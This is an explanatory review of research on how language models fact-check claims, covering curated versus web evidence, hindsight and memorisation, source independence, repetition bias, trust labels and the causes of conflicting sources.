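*Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2025) tested how well 15 models from OpenAI, Google, Meta and DeepSeek could predict the ratings that PolitiFact, a US fact-checking organisation, gave to claims between 2007 and October 2024. Newer models have since replaced those tested, which included GPT-4o, o1, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek-R1. The study compared memory, reasoning, web search and curated evidence, and its main comparison used 6,137 claims.

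PolitiFact's scale has six labels, from "True" to "Pants on Fire", and calling a mostly true claim "True" counts as an error. Random guessing would give a macro F1 of roughly 0.16. The standard models scored about 0.1 to 0.3 from memory alone. Reasoning added 0.06 on average. Web search added 0.50 for GPT-4o and 0.35 for GPT-4o mini, but the Gemini models did worse with it and almost never cited a page.

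DeVerna and colleagues supplied the curated evidence by building a database of summaries of PolitiFact's articles and giving each model the ones closest to the claim. GPT-4o scored highest, at 0.90. Stanford's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* reports that it scored 0.27 without the summaries, and that the researchers concluded that models are limited by their access to information, not by how they reason about it.

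The experiment can't establish that conclusion, because every summary ended with PolitiFact's verdict. The right summary was among the top six for 98% of claims, so a model could usually find the matching claim and copy its rating. The 0.90 shows that models can use an existing fact-check, but not that they can weigh evidence and reach a verdict.

Pavlíček and colleagues made a fairer comparison by testing one 9-billion-parameter model on the same 293 claims from AVeriTeC and two versions of FEVER, first with small collections of passages chosen by annotators, then with the full collections of web pages or Wikipedia passages. Accuracy was 17 to 29 points lower with the full collections. More elaborate search strategies, such as planning questions or checking whether the evidence was sufficient, did not restore the lost accuracy.

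But curated evidence didn't prevent every error. With the small collections, the system wrongly answered "not enough information" for 34 claims that were true or false, although it had complete evidence for 33 of them. The model abstained on 15 of those 33 and gave a definite verdict on the other 18, but an automatic check overruled it. One of these 18 claims was that Labor Day cannot honour workers' contributions. The model found the right sentence and reasoned that the claim was false, but then wrote "supported" as its verdict. Because no passage supported the claim, the check changed the verdict to "not enough information", an error that more searching would not have fixed.

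### Why open search fails

The system often generates the wrong questions. Schlichtkrull and colleagues examined 20 AVeriTeC claims by hand and found that Google results for the claim and for a model's questions contained useful evidence for only nine. With the annotators' questions, they would have done so for 16.

Sometimes nobody has published the evidence that would refute a false claim. Schlichtkrull and colleagues discuss the claim that COVID-19 vaccines may kill sharks. The reasoning behind it is that manufacturers need a chemical extracted from sharks. A system given this reasoning can check whether they do, but one that only searches for vaccines and shark deaths is unlikely to find useful evidence. Curated evidence avoids the problem because a fact-checker has already worked out what to look for.

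Open search can also look better in tests than it is, because published fact-checks appear in the results. GPT-4o with web search linked to the exact PolitiFact article in 46% of its answers. This is helpful for chatbot users, but researchers can't tell from such answers how the model would handle a claim that nobody has checked. Excluding the original article doesn't solve this, as *Credible, Unreliable or Leaked?* (2024) points out, because other organisations may have checked the same claim or repeated the verdict. Automatic filters make mistakes too. The filter in *Missing Counter-Evidence Renders NLP Fact-Checking Unrealistic for Misinformation* (2022), which looks for fact-checkers' web addresses and typical phrases, sometimes removed articles that merely discussed fake news.

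### Claims too new to have evidence

A new claim may have no fact-check and little other evidence, and the right verdict can change later. *No Hindsight for LLM Fact-Checkers* (Lu and Setiawan, 2026) gives the example of the claim that COVID-19 was manufactured in a laboratory. Facebook removed posts making this claim in early 2020 but allowed them again in May 2021, after the theory that the virus leaked from a laboratory began to get serious attention.

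AVeriTeC's annotators were supposed to use only pages published before the claim. Lu and Setiawan checked the pages they could date reliably for supported and refuted claims, and found that 18.8% were published later. Their model judged 84.4% of claims correctly with all the evidence, and 78.2% with only the pages known to predate the claim. They attribute about half of that difference to hindsight. Much of the rest probably came from having more evidence, since their filter also removed pages they couldn't date.

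A model may also have memorised from its training data whether a claim is true. Lu and Setiawan tested a model without giving it any evidence. When they replaced the names in each claim with placeholders, the share of true claims it correctly identified fell from 42% to 13%. It rated the claim that Russia had developed a COVID-19 vaccine as certainly true, but rejected the same claim about an unnamed country. Removing a name also makes a claim vaguer, so memorisation may not explain the whole drop.

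A chatbot checking a claim made this morning can't draw on later evidence or memory, so "not enough evidence" will often be the only honest verdict. Current training gives models little practice at reaching that verdict. Only 9% of AVeriTeC's training claims have that label, and Pavlíček and colleagues note that no system in the 2025 contest scored above 0.1 on either that label or "conflicting evidence".

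## When several sources count as independent confirmation

A search often returns several pages that make the same claim. Their agreement counts as independent confirmation only if they did not copy one another or rely on the same original source.

### What a second source adds

Suppose a local blog reports that the town's hospital is closing its maternity ward. Before seeing the report, a reader gives this claim a probability of 0.2. The blog would publish the story with probability 0.6 if it were true and 0.2 if it were false. Bayes' rule compares the two ways in which the report could have come about:

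- The claim is true and the blog publishes it: 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12.
- The claim is false and the blog publishes it: 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16.

The reader's new probability is the true case's share of the total, 0.12 / (0.12 + 0.16) = 0.43.

The reader then finds the story in a newspaper. The newspaper either does its own reporting, which is as reliable as the blog's, or copies whatever the blog prints. The table shows how much the newspaper's report adds.

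| The newspaper | Chance that it prints the blog's story if true | Chance if false | True, and both publish | False, and both publish | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never copies | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.072 | 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.032 | 0.072 / 0.104 = 0.69 |
| Copies half the time | 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.8 | 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6 | 0.2 × 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.096 | 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.096 | 0.096 / 0.192 = 0.50 |
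| Always copies | 1 | 1 | 0.2 × 0.6 × 1 = 0.12 | 0.8 × 0.2 × 1 = 0.16 | 0.12 / 0.28 = 0.43 |

A newspaper that always copies leaves the probability where it was, and so would a thousand others like it.

A report's likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the report is if the claim is true than if it is false. The blog's ratio is 0.6 / 0.2 = 3. Once the blog has published, the newspaper's ratio is 3 if it never copies the blog, 0.8 / 0.6 ≈ 1.33 if it copies half the time, and 1 if it always copies. These ratios multiply, so four newspapers that each copy half the time, deciding separately, add slightly more evidence than one independent newspaper (1.33⁴ ≈ 3.2, compared with 3).

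Reliable sources will often agree even if they are independent. Barnett points out in *Belief Dependence* that two students who each get five out of six true-or-false questions right must agree on at least two thirds of them, even if they never speak. He therefore defines two sources as independent if learning that one made a claim does not change the probability that the other did, both given that the claim is true and given that it is false.

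### Does it matter how many experts agree?

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, argues that a layperson choosing between two experts who disagree should not simply side with the one whom more of the other experts support. He gives the example of a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. The followers are as reliable as the guru, since they hold the same opinions, but their agreement is no further evidence that he is right.

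His argument uses the same likelihood ratios. Let H be the claim, and let X and Y stand for two experts' believing it. Then

P(X and Y | H) / P(X and Y | not H) = [P(X | H) / P(X | not H)] × [P(Y | X, H) / P(Y | X, not H)].

If Y follows X blindly, both probabilities in the last fraction are 1, so Y's opinion drops out. It also drops out if Y follows X only 80% or 40% of the time, provided that the rate is the same whether H is true or false. Goldman calls such a person a "non-discriminating reflector". Y's agreement counts only if

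P(Y | X, H) > P(Y | X, not H).

Y can meet this condition by gathering separate evidence, for example from another experiment, or by looking for flaws in X's reasons. Suppose the newspaper takes all its stories from the blog, prints all the true ones, and catches and drops half of the false ones. The reader's probability rises to 0.12 / (0.12 + 0.08) = 0.60, which is higher than for the newspaper that does its own reporting half the time and otherwise copies blindly.

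Goldman concludes that a small group of reliable, independent experts can outweigh a larger group whose members repeat one another. If creationists outnumbered evolutionary scientists, that alone would give a layperson no reason to side with them.

The philosopher John Pollock suggested to Goldman that we could still count experts by default, assuming that one expert's opinion doesn't affect another's unless we have evidence that it does. Goldman replied that this is a poor default because people who work in the same field very often share influences. His reply seems even stronger for web pages, which anybody can copy in seconds.

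Coady (2007), in *When experts disagree*, rejects Goldman's principle and gives a qualified defence of going by the numbers. Alves and Posselt, in *Desacordo e deferência a especialistas*, explain his objection with the example of people who trust a particular weather forecaster. Even if they know little about the weather, they can be good judges of forecasters if they know the forecaster's record. Their trust is then a reason to believe the forecast, even though they only repeat it.

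We can add this to the hospital example. Suppose the reader thinks the blog is equally likely to be careful or careless. A careful blog has the probabilities given above, while a careless one publishes the story with probability 0.6 whether or not it is true. The blog's report now raises the reader's probability that the story is true only from 0.2 to 0.27. If the reader then learns that the newspaper reprints stories only from careful blogs, and that it reprinted this one, the probability rises to 0.43, even though nobody at the newspaper has looked into the maternity ward.

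So Coady is right that a copy can provide evidence. But the example also fits Goldman's inequality, because true stories come more often from careful blogs, so the newspaper is more likely to reprint a story if it is true (0.5) than if it is false (0.25). The evidence is also limited, because the copy raises the probability only to 0.43, the value for one careful source, and a second newspaper with the same reliable policy would add nothing.

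The philosopher Jennifer Lackey made a similar objection in 2013. Barnett answers it by separating the copying from the judgement behind it. If we already know that the newspaper considers the blog careful, we learn nothing more when the newspaper reprints one of the blog's stories.

### Agreement without copying

Sources can also fail to be independent even if they have had no contact. Barnett imagines that millions of people judge the sex of chickens by how they walk, while one person, Dawn, goes by their head movements. Both methods are right 90% of the time, and nobody ever misapplies them. If everyone else thinks a certain chicken is male and Dawn thinks it is female, each answer has a 50% chance of being right. The millions may never have met, but they all use the same method, so anyone who knows one of their answers can predict the rest.

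Fifty journalists might separately download the same government spreadsheet and report its figures correctly. This confirms what the spreadsheet contains, but if the figures are wrong, all fifty articles will be wrong too.

Barnett also describes a student who asks three friends for their answers and adopts the most popular one. She may be more reliable than any of them, but someone who already knows their answers learns nothing from hers. Similarly, an encyclopedia article that summarises three newspaper reports may be the best single page to read, but it adds little for a chatbot that has read all three.

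### Repetition bias

Language models can shift towards a claim just because it appears more often in their input. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) measured this in *Whose Facts Win?*, using 13 open models with 3 to 72 billion parameters from the Qwen2.5, OLMo-2, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families. Newer models have since replaced many of them.

The researchers used invented people, places, organisations and products, so that a model couldn't have learned the right answer in training. Each prompt contained two tables about the same invented thing, identical except for one detail. For example, one table gave Sarah Kim's date of birth as 15 October 1986 and the other as 14 August 1987. The model had to choose between the dates by answering with a single letter. The researchers showed each of the 7,440 pairs in both orders because the tables' positions affect which one many models choose.

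They then attributed the tables to invented sources of four kinds: government agencies, newspapers, named people and social media users. The preference for a source is

P(its answer | sources shown) − P(its answer | no sources shown),

averaged over all the pairs. If a model gives the 1986 date a probability of 50% without sources, and 65% when that table comes from a civil registry and the other from a social media user, its preference for the registry is 15 percentage points. Subtracting the result without sources removes any preference for the date itself.

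All 13 models favoured information with a source over information labelled as having none. Overall, they favoured government agencies over newspapers, and newspapers over individuals. Eleven models ranked both kinds of institution above both kinds of individual. They also favoured newspapers with a higher circulation and social media users with more followers.

When the researchers added the option "Can't be answered", most models seldom used it. Abstaining was the only reasonable choice without any sources to go by, but eight of the 13 models gave this option a probability below 10%. The highest figure was 59.4%, for Qwen2.5-32B.

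Next, the researchers tested whether models respond to the number of sources or to the number of times they see a claim. A government agency always supported one answer in a single table. The other answer came from social media in one of three ways:

| Support for the social media answer | Average change in preference |
|---|---|
| Two users, each with their own copy of the table | 33.90 points |
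| Two users, both named above one table | 6.17 points |
| One user, with the same table printed twice | 30.04 points |

Repeating a table swayed the models more than naming a second user as its source. Naming a second user made little difference, and the models still favoured the government's answer. When the table appeared twice, all 13 models switched to the social media answer, even if both copies came from the same user. Repeating a table that had no source also had this effect. A model that counted sources would react equally to two users whether they shared one table or each supplied a copy, and would ignore a second copy from the same user.

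The two users weren't clearly independent, though. Their tables matched in every detail, down to hair colour and weight, so one user may well have copied the other. The experiment shows that models give weight to mere repetition, but not how much weight they would give to a second source that had clearly done its own research.

People have a similar bias, known as the illusory truth effect. Schuster and colleagues note that people rate a statement as more accurate after a single repetition.

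### Training a model to ignore repetition

The simplest remedy is to instruct the models directly. Schuster and colleagues told them to consider which sources supported each answer and how credible those sources were, and not to let mere repetition influence the choice. This reduced the bias, but only the largest Llama model returned to its original ranking of sources.

They then trained Gemma-3-4B, one of the smallest models, by distillation, in which a "student" model learns to reproduce a "teacher" model's probabilities. Here the teacher was the original Gemma and the student was a copy with a small set of extra adjustable parameters. Training minimised

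loss = 0.2 × D(teacher without repetition, student without repetition) + 0.8 × D(teacher without repetition, student with repetition).

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities match and grows as they become more different. The part with a weight of 0.2 keeps the student close to the original model on ordinary prompts. The other part trains it to give the same answer when one of the tables appears twice.

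Suppose the teacher gives two dates probabilities of 70% and 30%. The student gives the same probabilities on the ordinary prompt, but 40% and 60% when the table with the second date appears twice. Then D is 0 for the ordinary prompt and 0.7 × ln(0.7/0.4) + 0.3 × ln(0.3/0.6) = 0.18 for the prompt with the repeated table, so the loss is 0.8 × 0.18 = 0.15. Training reduces the loss by moving the student back towards 70% and 30%.

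The researchers trained the model only on newspapers and named people, then tested it on government agencies and social media users. They also told it to consider how credible the sources were. When the test set a government agency against a table with no source, the effect of repetition fell by 79.2%, from 45.9 to 9.55 points. The model's preference for the agency when nothing was repeated fell from 29.6 to 21.5 points, 72.5% of its original size. When the test set a government agency against a social media user, the effect of repetition fell by 78.3%, and the preference for the agency rose from 3.4 to 9.1 points.

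These results come from the training and the instruction together, so we can't credit the training with all of the improvement. The method also copies the original model's preferences, whether or not they are sensible. It teaches a model to ignore a repeated table, but not to work out how much evidence a second source adds.

The forced choice further limits the conclusions because the models had to pick a letter without reasoning first. A chatbot writing a normal answer could notice that two tables were identical, or give both dates and say where each came from. The conflicting details were also equally plausible, whereas a chatbot reading a conspiracy theory about the moon landings has plenty of knowledge that contradicts it. Schuster and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know whether their method would work in more realistic settings.

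### Networks of copied articles

Copying is often harmless, as when hundreds of newspapers run the same news agency report openly and with permission. But someone who wants to spread a false story can also publish it on many websites with different names, perhaps reworded or translated. A chatbot that searches for the subject may retrieve several copies that each look like a separate source. The danger is greatest when few other pages discuss the claim, because the copies may then be most of what the search finds.

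Copies can also affect a model through its training text. Krestnikov's experiment with maths problems suggested that models are worse at filtering out consistent errors than errors that vary at random.

Schuster and colleagues see their results as evidence that chatbots are vulnerable to repeated disinformation, and cite a 2024 report by NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites. Their test with two users and two identical tables is the most similar of the three to a network of copied articles. One extra copy under another name was enough to reverse the preference for a government agency in all 13 models. The test can't show how often real networks succeed, because a chatbot first has to retrieve their pages, and may then recognise the sites or find better ones.

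A system could delete duplicates before the model reads them. This is easy when the text is identical, but much harder when someone has reworded it. Deleting apparent duplicates can also remove real evidence, since two reporters working separately may publish the same fact in similar words. If the blog and the newspaper in the hospital example were independent, deleting one report as a duplicate would wrongly reduce the probability from 0.69 to 0.43.

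A better approach is to trace each page to its origin and count origins instead of pages. Signs that pages share an origin include a credit to a news agency, an identical quotation, a link to the same study, and the same unusual mistake. If the chatbot can't find the origin, it can say that several sites report the claim but that it couldn't determine whether they are independent.

### Requiring several sources

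Dunn's *Improving Human Evaluation of Factual Accuracy in Language Models*, an early proposal from a University of Chicago research fellowship, recommends that models cite several reliable sources for a claim. Human evaluators should then check the answer against another reliable source that they find themselves. Otherwise, a model could cite only the few pages that agree with it.

Dunn managed to defeat his own procedure with the claim that scientists have conclusively shown the existence of precognition, the supposed paranormal ability to foresee events. As support, he found a specialist dictionary, a news article from the Canadian broadcaster CBC, an entry in *Encyclopaedia Britannica* and two books by academics. An evaluator looking for one more source would probably find another that supports the claim. Dunn suspects that this is because believers use the word more than sceptics do,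 so a search for it mostly finds believers' work.

Part of the problem was that Dunn used a loose standard, counting a source if a reader could reasonably take it to support the claim. "Conclusively shown" is a strong claim to rest on an encyclopedia entry. But a stricter standard wouldn't correct a search that mostly returns sources on one side.

Biswas and Uzuner (2026), in *Contradiction to Consensus*, tried to make the search itself more balanced. Their system works in four steps:

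1. A language model writes a negated version of the claim.
2. The system searches Wikipedia, Google and PubMed, a database of medical research, for both versions.
3. It picks out the most relevant sentences from each source, removes overlaps and merges the rest.
4. Another model reads the merged evidence and gives a verdict.

The researchers tested this with five models, none of which they trained for the task. Searching for both versions usually improved accuracy, typically by 2–10% in relative terms. On biomedical claims in the SciFact dataset, Llama 70B's accuracy with Google rose from 55.0% to 60.7%. Accuracy fell slightly in some other combinations.

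It's not clear that the negation caused the improvement, because some of the negated claims didn't contradict the originals. The system turned "5% of perinatal mortality is due to low birth weight" into "95% of perinatal mortality is not due to low birth weight", which means the same thing. It turned a claim that vitamin B12 deficiency increases homocysteine, an amino acid in the blood, into a claim that a surplus decreases it, and both could be true. Some of the benefit may have come from searching twice with different wording.

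Merging the three sources had mixed results. The table compares the five models' average accuracy with Google alone, using both versions of the claim, and with all three sources.

| Dataset | Google alone | All three sources |
|---|---|---|
| SciFact (biomedical claims) | 59.8% | 60.3% |
| AVeriTeC (claims from fact-checking articles) | 43.0% | 47.6% |
| PubHealth (health claims) | 50.1% | 50.3% |
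| LIAR (political claims) | 39.8% | 29.8% |

Merging sources helped on AVeriTeC, made almost no difference on the two health datasets and lowered accuracy for all five models on LIAR. PubMed contains little about American politics, the subject of LIAR's claims, and models that used it alone were right about only 20% of them. Adding its sentences to Google's probably obscured the useful evidence. Biswas and Uzuner emphasise larger gains, such as 68.8% for Llama 405B on AVeriTeC, but that is a relative increase over Wikipedia alone. Compared with Google, the same model's accuracy rose from 44.4% to 57.4%.

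The system also measures disagreement between the sources. The model judges the claim separately using each source's evidence, and the system records both the verdict and its probability. If the model refutes a claim with 95% probability using PubMed's evidence and 55% using Google's, the verdicts agree but Google's evidence is much less decisive. Models were generally most confident when all three sources led to the same verdict, and least confident when all three verdicts differed.

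Users would learn more from seeing this disagreement than from a single verdict. But three matching verdicts may not be independent confirmation. Google's results can include pages from Wikipedia and PubMed, so the same article could count more than once. The same model also reads all the evidence, and like Barnett's millions of chicken-watchers, it may make the same mistake each time.

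## Weighing reliable against unreliable sources, and reporting disagreement

Independent sources can disagree, and some are more reliable than others. A checking system can consider a source's reliability when it reaches a verdict on a claim, when it judges how confident to be in that verdict, or when it decides whether to search for more evidence. An unreliable source is clearly a reason to be less confident and search again, but whether it should also change the verdict is disputed.

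### Should reliability change the verdict?

Su, Yang and Zhang (2026), in *Multi-Channel Mitigation of Source-Trust Shortcuts in Fact-Checking RL Agents*, start from the rule that only the content of the evidence decides the verdict. One reason is that reliability labels usually come from a rating service or a list, so they can be wrong or out of date, and an attacker might change them. Another is that a system can already express doubt by lowering its confidence or asking for more evidence, so it loses no information by basing the verdict on the text.

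The rival position lets reliability change the verdict too. In the weaker version, a system abstains when all its sources are unreliable, which Su and colleagues accept as defensible. In the stronger version, a reliable source can also outweigh an unreliable one. *Resolving Conflicting Evidence in Automated Fact-Checking* (Ge, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a claim that the footballer Paul Pogba retired from international football over President Macron's comments on Islamist terrorism. Mehr News Agency, which a rating site lists as untrustworthy, supports the claim, and the BBC contradicts it. If both articles are equally clear, a system can't tell from their content which one is right.

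Two cases show where each position works. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that the town council has voted to close a library.

- **An anonymous post with a checkable document.** The post links to the minutes on the council's website, and the minutes record the vote. Once the system has read them, it no longer matters who posted the link. A system that abstained because of the anonymous account would ignore excellent evidence. If the post contained only a screenshot, which anyone could fake, the system should look for the original.
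- **A reputable newspaper with no document.** The article attributes the news to unnamed officials, so the reader has little to go on except the newspaper's record. If it is 12 times as likely to print such a story when it is true as when it is false, the probability rises to 0.75. If an anonymous account with a ratio of 2 posted the same sentence, the probability would rise only to 0.33.

The first case supports judging by content. In the second, giving the newspaper's story and the anonymous post the same verdict would be hard to defend.

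The dispute is partly about what a verdict means. A source's reliability is irrelevant if "supported" means only that the claim matches the evidence, but it matters if "supported" means that the claim is probably true. Chatbot users usually want to know whether the claim is true, but a chatbot can also tell them what the source says. For example, it can report that a post says the library will close and that no reliable source confirms it.

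### Swapping the labels

Su and colleagues built TRUSTSWAP to test how models respond to reliability labels. It has 1,584 claims: 984 from AVeriTeC, 400 from Ge and colleagues' dataset of conflicting evidence, and 200 biomedical claims from SciFact. Each piece of evidence is labelled with its website's name and a trust level of high, medium, low or unknown. The trust levels come from a hand-made list of about 150 sites, ratings from the website Media Bias/Fact Check, and rules for domain endings such as ".gov". Government sites count as high-trust, although an official body can depart from the scientific consensus.

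The model outputs a verdict, a confidence between 0 and 1, and whether more evidence is needed. The researchers then swap all the "high" and "low" labels, leave the texts and site names unchanged, and prompt the model again.

They tested two sizes of Qwen3, each before and after GRPO training for fact-checking. They also tested Veri-R1, the small model that He and colleagues trained to search for evidence. The models' confidence and their requests for evidence each changed in the intended direction in 49 of 50 comparisons. When the swap lowered trust, the models became less confident and asked for further evidence more often. When it raised trust, they did the reverse.

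But the verdicts often changed as well. When a Qwen3 model was at least 70% confident before or after the swap, its verdict changed in 4–23% of cases, depending on the model, dataset and prompt. For Veri-R1 the range was 16–50%, though the researchers used their own prompt format instead of the one it was trained with.

Most of these changes were to or from "not enough evidence". For example, a Qwen3 model accepted the claim that ICE, the US immigration enforcement agency, had removed thousands of gang members. Its evidence was two figures from the agency's website, 5,396 and 5,872. When the site's label changed to "low", the model abstained.

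Other changes were reversals between "supported" and "refuted". For the claim that people did not practise social distancing at the funeral of the civil rights leader John Lewis, raising the label on a Facebook post from "low" to "high" changed the verdict from "supported" to the correct "refuted", with a confidence of 0.95 both times. Most reversals are harder to justify. For the smaller trained model, 74% of reversals occurred when the swap lowered the trust of all the high-trust sources together. Lower trust may be a reason to doubt the evidence, but it is not a reason to conclude the opposite.

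The table shows results on AVeriTeC with a prompt that contained no advice on using the labels. Figures may not add up exactly because of rounding.

| Model | Verdict changed | To or from "not enough evidence" | Between "supported" and "refuted" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 7.6% | 6.4% | 1.2% |
| Qwen3-4B after GRPO | 8.9% | 7.0% | 1.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 10.5% | 6.3% | 4.2% |
| Qwen3-8B after GRPO | 15.0% | 12.5% | 2.6% |
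| Veri-R1 | 20.3% | 17.7% | 2.6% |

Training raised the larger Qwen3 model's rate from 10.5% to 15.0%, although the reward made no reference to the labels. The rate also rose with the other prompt and on the other datasets. Su and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning can make models rely more on labels. But the whole increase came from abstentions, while reversals fell. Anyone who thinks weak sources justify abstention could consider the trained model better.

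These rates also come from an artificial situation. The swap leaves the site's name in place, so the model reads that the agency's website is a low-trust source for the agency's own figures. This is a good test of how a model reacts to false labels, but it is less informative about how a model would use correct ones.

### Why stating the rule backfired

Su and colleagues also tried a prompt stating their rule that the content of the evidence determines the verdict and the trust label must not flip it. With this prompt, the verdicts changed more often in 14 of 15 combinations of model and dataset. For the smaller trained model on AVeriTeC, the rate rose from 8.9% to 20.0%.

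The likely cause is another instruction in the same prompt, to ask for more evidence "rather than committing to a definitive verdict" if the only evidence came from low-trust sources. A model that followed this instruction would abstain when the swap turned all the high labels into low ones. Abstentions accounted for 18.6 of the 20.0 points, while reversals on AVeriTeC fell for three of the five models.

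Su and colleagues infer that prompting alone is not enough. Their experiment can't establish this, because they told models both to ignore the labels when choosing a verdict and to withhold a verdict because of the labels. A fairer test would include only the first instruction.

### Training on both versions

Their remedy is to train with GRPO on each claim twice, once with the original labels and once with the labels swapped. The correct verdict is the same both times, so a model that changes its verdict with the labels loses reward on at least one version. GRPO treats the two versions as separate groups, so it compares each answer only with others based on the same labels. The reward doesn't depend on confidence or requests for more evidence, so the model can adjust both freely.

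With Qwen3-4B, this lowered the rate of changed verdicts by a relative 7–35% in four of six settings (three datasets with two prompts each). On AVeriTeC with the prompt that gave no advice, the rate fell from 8.9% to 7.8%, and accuracy stayed at about 62%. The model still adjusted its confidence and its requests for evidence. It also changed its verdict less often (6.5%, compared with 7.9%) when the researchers removed the labels altogether, which they had not done in training.

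The improvement was modest and came from fewer unnecessary abstentions. Reversals stayed at 1.9%. With Qwen3-8B, the method had no detectable effect in any setting. On AVeriTeC the rate was 14.7%, compared with 15.0% after ordinary GRPO. Su and colleagues suggest that the lack of effect may be because they cut the larger model's learning rate to a quarter after the original rate made its training unstable.

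Among the 311 training claims, every claim with a low-trust source had the correct verdict "refuted", so the models could have wrongly learned to treat a low-trust label as a sign that a claim is false. Adding copies with swapped labels weakens that association. A larger set in which reliable and unreliable sources each accompanied both true and false claims would be better for training.

### Giving a model information about its sources

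Other methods use source reliability to guide the answer. Su and colleagues cite *Not All Contexts Are Equal* (Pan and colleagues, 2024) and *CrAM* (Deng and colleagues, 2025), which give models reliability scores for documents so that the models rely less on weak ones. Ge and colleagues compared several ways to use such information on their dataset, CONFACT. They searched Google for claims that fact-checkers had rated, and GPT-4 found both supporting and refuting pages for 611 of them. Human annotators confirmed the conflict for 287 of those.

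The table shows macro F1 on those 287 claims, since 82% of them are false. The source information came from Media Bias/Fact Check.

| Use of source information | Llama 3.1 | Qwen2 | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.8 | 67.8 | 67.9 |
| Remove pages from unreliable sites | 63.0 | 67.8 | 68.2 |
| Rank passages by relevance and credibility | 60.5 | 61.7 | 64.1 |
| Describe each source next to its passage | 66.5 | 68.1 | 69.8 |

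Describing the sources helped all three models a little, while ranking them by credibility made all three worse. Ge and colleagues explain that the most credible site may not have the most useful passage, and that a single score loses much of what a description contains. They also warn that removing unreliable pages can hide what a false claim looks like and where it came from. These results favour including unreliable sources and telling the model that they are unreliable.

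The ratings are also limited. Media Bias/Fact Check had flagged only 30% of CONFACT's misleading sources as unreliable, so a filter based on its ratings would miss most of them. *Brand-as-Memory* (2026), a study of how models judge news outlets, calls the ratings contested and centred on the English-speaking world. Many real sites are of medium credibility, which is a further problem. *The Synthetic Web* (2026), which describes an artificial internet for testing AI systems, leaves out such sites because models struggled to tell them from good and bad ones.

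### Judging a page by its text

Without information about the source, a model can judge a passage only by its text. In *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024) asked five models of the time yes-or-no questions, such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer. Each prompt included one real web passage supporting "yes" and one supporting "no", and the researchers tested each pair in both orders. A passage's win rate was the share of its pairings in which the model gave the answer the passage supported.

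The researchers then edited the passages and measured how the win rate changed. Adding scientific references or rewriting a passage in more objective language had no effect or made it less convincing. Passages won much more often when the researchers added an opening sentence stating that the text was about the question. The models apparently responded more to how closely a passage matched the question than to the signs of quality that people look for.

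The experiment was somewhat artificial because the models had to answer "yes" or "no" from the text alone, without the web address or the date. *MillStone* (2025), a later test of how evidence affects models' opinions, objects that the wording of the prompts may have strongly biased the answers. The five models, which included GPT-4 and Llama 2, are also long out of date, and current ones may weigh evidence differently.

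When Schuster and colleagues named the sources in a later study, models preferred information from government agencies and newspapers over information from individuals. *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (2026) found that redundant documents changed models' answers more often than diverse ones, another sign of repetition bias.

### Which sites chatbots cite

Chatbots also affect the quality of their evidence by choosing which pages to cite. Vykopal, Pikuliak and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants*, studied this in the second half of 2025. They took 100 claims from fact-checkers' articles about health, climate change, US politics, the war in Ukraine and local issues, and put each claim to the chatbots in six ways, three as someone checking it and three as someone who believed it. The credibility figures exclude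 unrated sites.

| | GPT-4o | GPT-5 | Perplexity | Qwen Chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sources cited per answer | 14 | 20 | 6 | 8 |
| Credible sources | 75.2% | 71.4% | 86.3% | 80.0% |
| Non-credible sources | 2.3% | 2.0% | 0.7% | 1.1% |
| Answers citing a disinformation site | 14% | 15% | 3.5% | 4% |
| Statements that non-credible sources support | 1.2% | 1.4% | 0.1% | 1.0% |

Only a small share of GPT-5's citations were to unreliable sources, but it gave 20 citations per answer, so about one answer in seven cited a disinformation site. A chatbot may cite such a site without trusting it, for example to show where a false story began. The figures in the last row are better evidence of harm, and they are low. Some answers were worse than the average, though. When Qwen Chat cited any unreliable source, such sources supported about 60% of the statements in its answer.

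The four chatbots had the most trouble with the war in Ukraine, where they cited about 130 disinformation sources, roughly three quarters of them with ties to Russian propaganda outlets. Results changed little when the user posed as a believer. GPT-4o's share of non-credible sources rose from 1.8% to 2.7%, which could be due to chance.

GPT-5 switched to a slower "thinking" mode in 58 of its 600 conversations. In those conversations, 85.8% of its rated sources were credible, compared with 69.8% in the rest. The extra reasoning may have helped, but GPT-5 switched modes on its own, so the two groups of conversations may also have involved different questions.

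The test probably makes all four products look better than they are, because fact-checkers had already covered these claims and fact-checking sites made up 16–35% of the citations. Newer versions have replaced several of these chatbots.

### Why sources disagree

Even reliable sources often give different answers. Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) argue in *DRAGged into Conflicts* that the right response depends on why the answers differ. The table gives examples from their work.

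| Reason | Example | What the answer should do |
|---|---|---|
| Outdated information | One page says that 244 people have visited the International Space Station, and a later one says 279. | Give the latest figure and its date. It may mention the older one as older. |
| Different meanings | The "biggest airport" is King Fahd in Saudi Arabia by area, but Atlanta by passengers. | Explain both meanings, without presenting them as a debate. |
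| Error | A page says that season 5 of *Prison Break* came out on 30 May 2017, the date of its last episode. It began on 4 April. | Give the correct date and disregard the wrong one. |
| Real controversy | Frankfurt and Vienna both claim to be the birthplace of the hot dog's sausage. | Say that the question is open and describe the competing views. |

Finding out why sources disagree can take careful reading. Search results for when Toyota "first came" gave 1933, 1937 and 1955. In the full articles, these dates belonged to different events, such as the start of a company division and the release of a car. Wan and colleagues found a similar case with coral snakes. Some pages placed them in Africa and others only in the United States, because the name covers both Old World and New World species. A chatbot could explain the difference or ask which snakes the user means.

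Cattan and colleagues' "real controversy" category needs more care than the other types because it covers both questions of value, such as whether humans are fundamentally good, and conflicting research, such as whether paracetamol works better than a placebo. They ask for a neutral summary in both cases. That suits the question about human nature, but a chatbot answering a medical question should also say which studies are stronger. Otherwise it risks false balance, presenting a settled question as if the competing views had comparable support.

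### Tests with conflicting sources

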